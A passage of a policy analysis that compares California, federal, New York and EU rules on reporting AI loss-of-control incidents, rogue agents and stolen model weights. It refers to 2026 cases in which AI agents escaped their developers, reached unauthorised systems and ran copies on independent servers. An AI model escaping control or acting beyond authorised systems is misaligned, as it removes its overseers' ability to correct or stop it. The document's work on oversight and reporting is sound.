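| 5. A model's weights are running elsewhere | Probably report, if the model is dangerous | Report | Report | Nothing |

### Observers who are not developers

The table's assumption is most generous in cases 2, 3 and 4, where someone other than the developer sees the agent first. None of the four proposals would require that person to report it.

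The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public send confidential reports to the Under Secretary, on much the same terms as in California. It would require reports from only one group of outsiders, the licensed "independent verification organisations" that the largest developers would have to hire to assess their safety measures continuously. If one of these auditors concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. An auditor with access to a developer's records might well notice an escape that the company had missed. But "imminent catastrophic risk" has the same threshold of mass harm as the state laws, so most of the escapes of 2026 would not have required a referral.

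SB 1047 would have required owners of very large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep records for seven years. The hosting firm in case 3 would not have had to do this for an agent that rented one ordinary server.

A law requiring victims to report rogue agents would be hard to write, because the company in case 2 cannot tell a rogue agent from one controlled by a criminal. A legislature could instead require companies that already report cyberattacks to say whether the intruder appeared to be an AI agent. None of these four proposals includes such a rule.

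### Objections to a wider duty

**Too many reports.** If the FRONTIER Act had covered every loss of control alleged in California's lawsuit, OpenAI alone would have had to send more than 80 reports, many perhaps about minor escapes. A competent staff could read that many. The greater problem is that a 72-hour deadline makes engineers write about trivial escapes while they may be dealing with a serious one. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first and a full report later, with periodic reports for less urgent events. They would allow a more relaxed timetable even for incidents like the Hugging Face attack. That seems too slow when nobody yet knows whether all the agents have stopped, though an immediate short notice would solve most of the problem.

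When Newsom signed SB 53, the Chamber of Progress complained that it made companies prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That objection is weaker now that Hugging Face has had to deal with a real attack. A one-page report also takes little effort to write, though monitoring takes far more. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards required "substantial engineering work", delayed its research and used a meaningful amount of computing power, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

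Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposal could give large firms a "moat" by imposing costs that smaller competitors cannot afford. OpenAI had made a similar argument to Newsom a year earlier, while lobbying for fewer state rules. Kimura accepts that the safeguards may be necessary anyway. His objection is much stronger against compulsory monitoring than against reporting. Few start-ups train models with more than 10^26 operations, and those that build products on another company's model would have no reporting duty under the FRONTIER Act.

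There are other reasons to be suspicious of OpenAI's motives. The Next Web cites a Business Insider journalist's view that the company can advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. It also notes that OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. Neither point makes monitoring a bad idea, but legislators have good reason to add the reporting duty that OpenAI left out.

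Arnold and Llerena warn that "loss of control" is hard to define and to prove, yet the FRONTIER Act makes it a separate category. A developer could be fined daily for misjudging a term that Congress had not defined. The Under Secretary could make rules about the form and content of reports, but the bill gives no express power to define loss of control. Congress could add a short definition, such as a model acting on systems that its developer had not authorised it to reach. That definition would cover the developer's agent in case 1 even if the off switch still worked.

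Cal OES is right that SB 53 does not cover every cybersecurity incident, but that is no reason to leave the law unchanged. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". A better objection to widening the law is that a state emergency office may lack the expertise to use the reports. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, still thinks the federal government should regulate AI safety instead. Arnold and Llerena agree that the federal government will often have the central role in national security, but they want the states to collect and share the information.

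### Steps towards new legislation

OpenAI published its request only ten days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August. On 18 September, Newsom ordered two state agencies, including Cal OES, to recommend how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hacks. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order also revived ideas from the bill he had vetoed, such as an emergency shutdown. That month he signed two laws on independent AI auditors, described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but they do not change what developers must report.

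In October, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. An authority with that power would still need some way to learn about a dangerous model. Leathley (2026) mentions the letter in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, an account of the Assembly's 27 October oversight hearing on SB 53. At the hearing, legislators questioned company executives about the agents their companies had lost control of. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan promised "a package of bills" as soon as the legislature was back in session.

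The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later. It recommends reporting more kinds of incident and cutting the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The deadline would be 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Although Cal OES reads SB 53 narrowly, it advised on the report and so helped to plan a wider law.

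If legislators adopted the phrase in Newsom's order, the developer in case 1 would probably have to report its agent. Case 2 would probably qualify too, once someone had traced the agent to its developer. A burglar's theft of weights in case 5 might not qualify unless the legislature also removed the injury requirement from the weights category. A 48-hour deadline would make little difference to the reporting of an unattributed agent, because the developer would still have to discover the incident first.

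Two of the recommendations would affect people outside the developer. One would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which could help the outside tester in case 1. The other would have developers work with cloud companies on plans to contain a dangerous model. Neither would require a cloud company to report an agent that the company itself found. The report also acknowledges that it is difficult to disable models already running on independent servers, as the copies in cases 3 and 5 are.

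The recommendations are not binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he intends to work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law, according to Al Bayan.

New York and the EU might not need new legislation to widen their reporting duties. New York's office can consider additional requirements once the RAISE Act takes effect in January. The Commission could settle how to read the Code of Practice's disputed entry on cybersecurity breaches, which would resolve much of case 5 for companies that have signed the Code.
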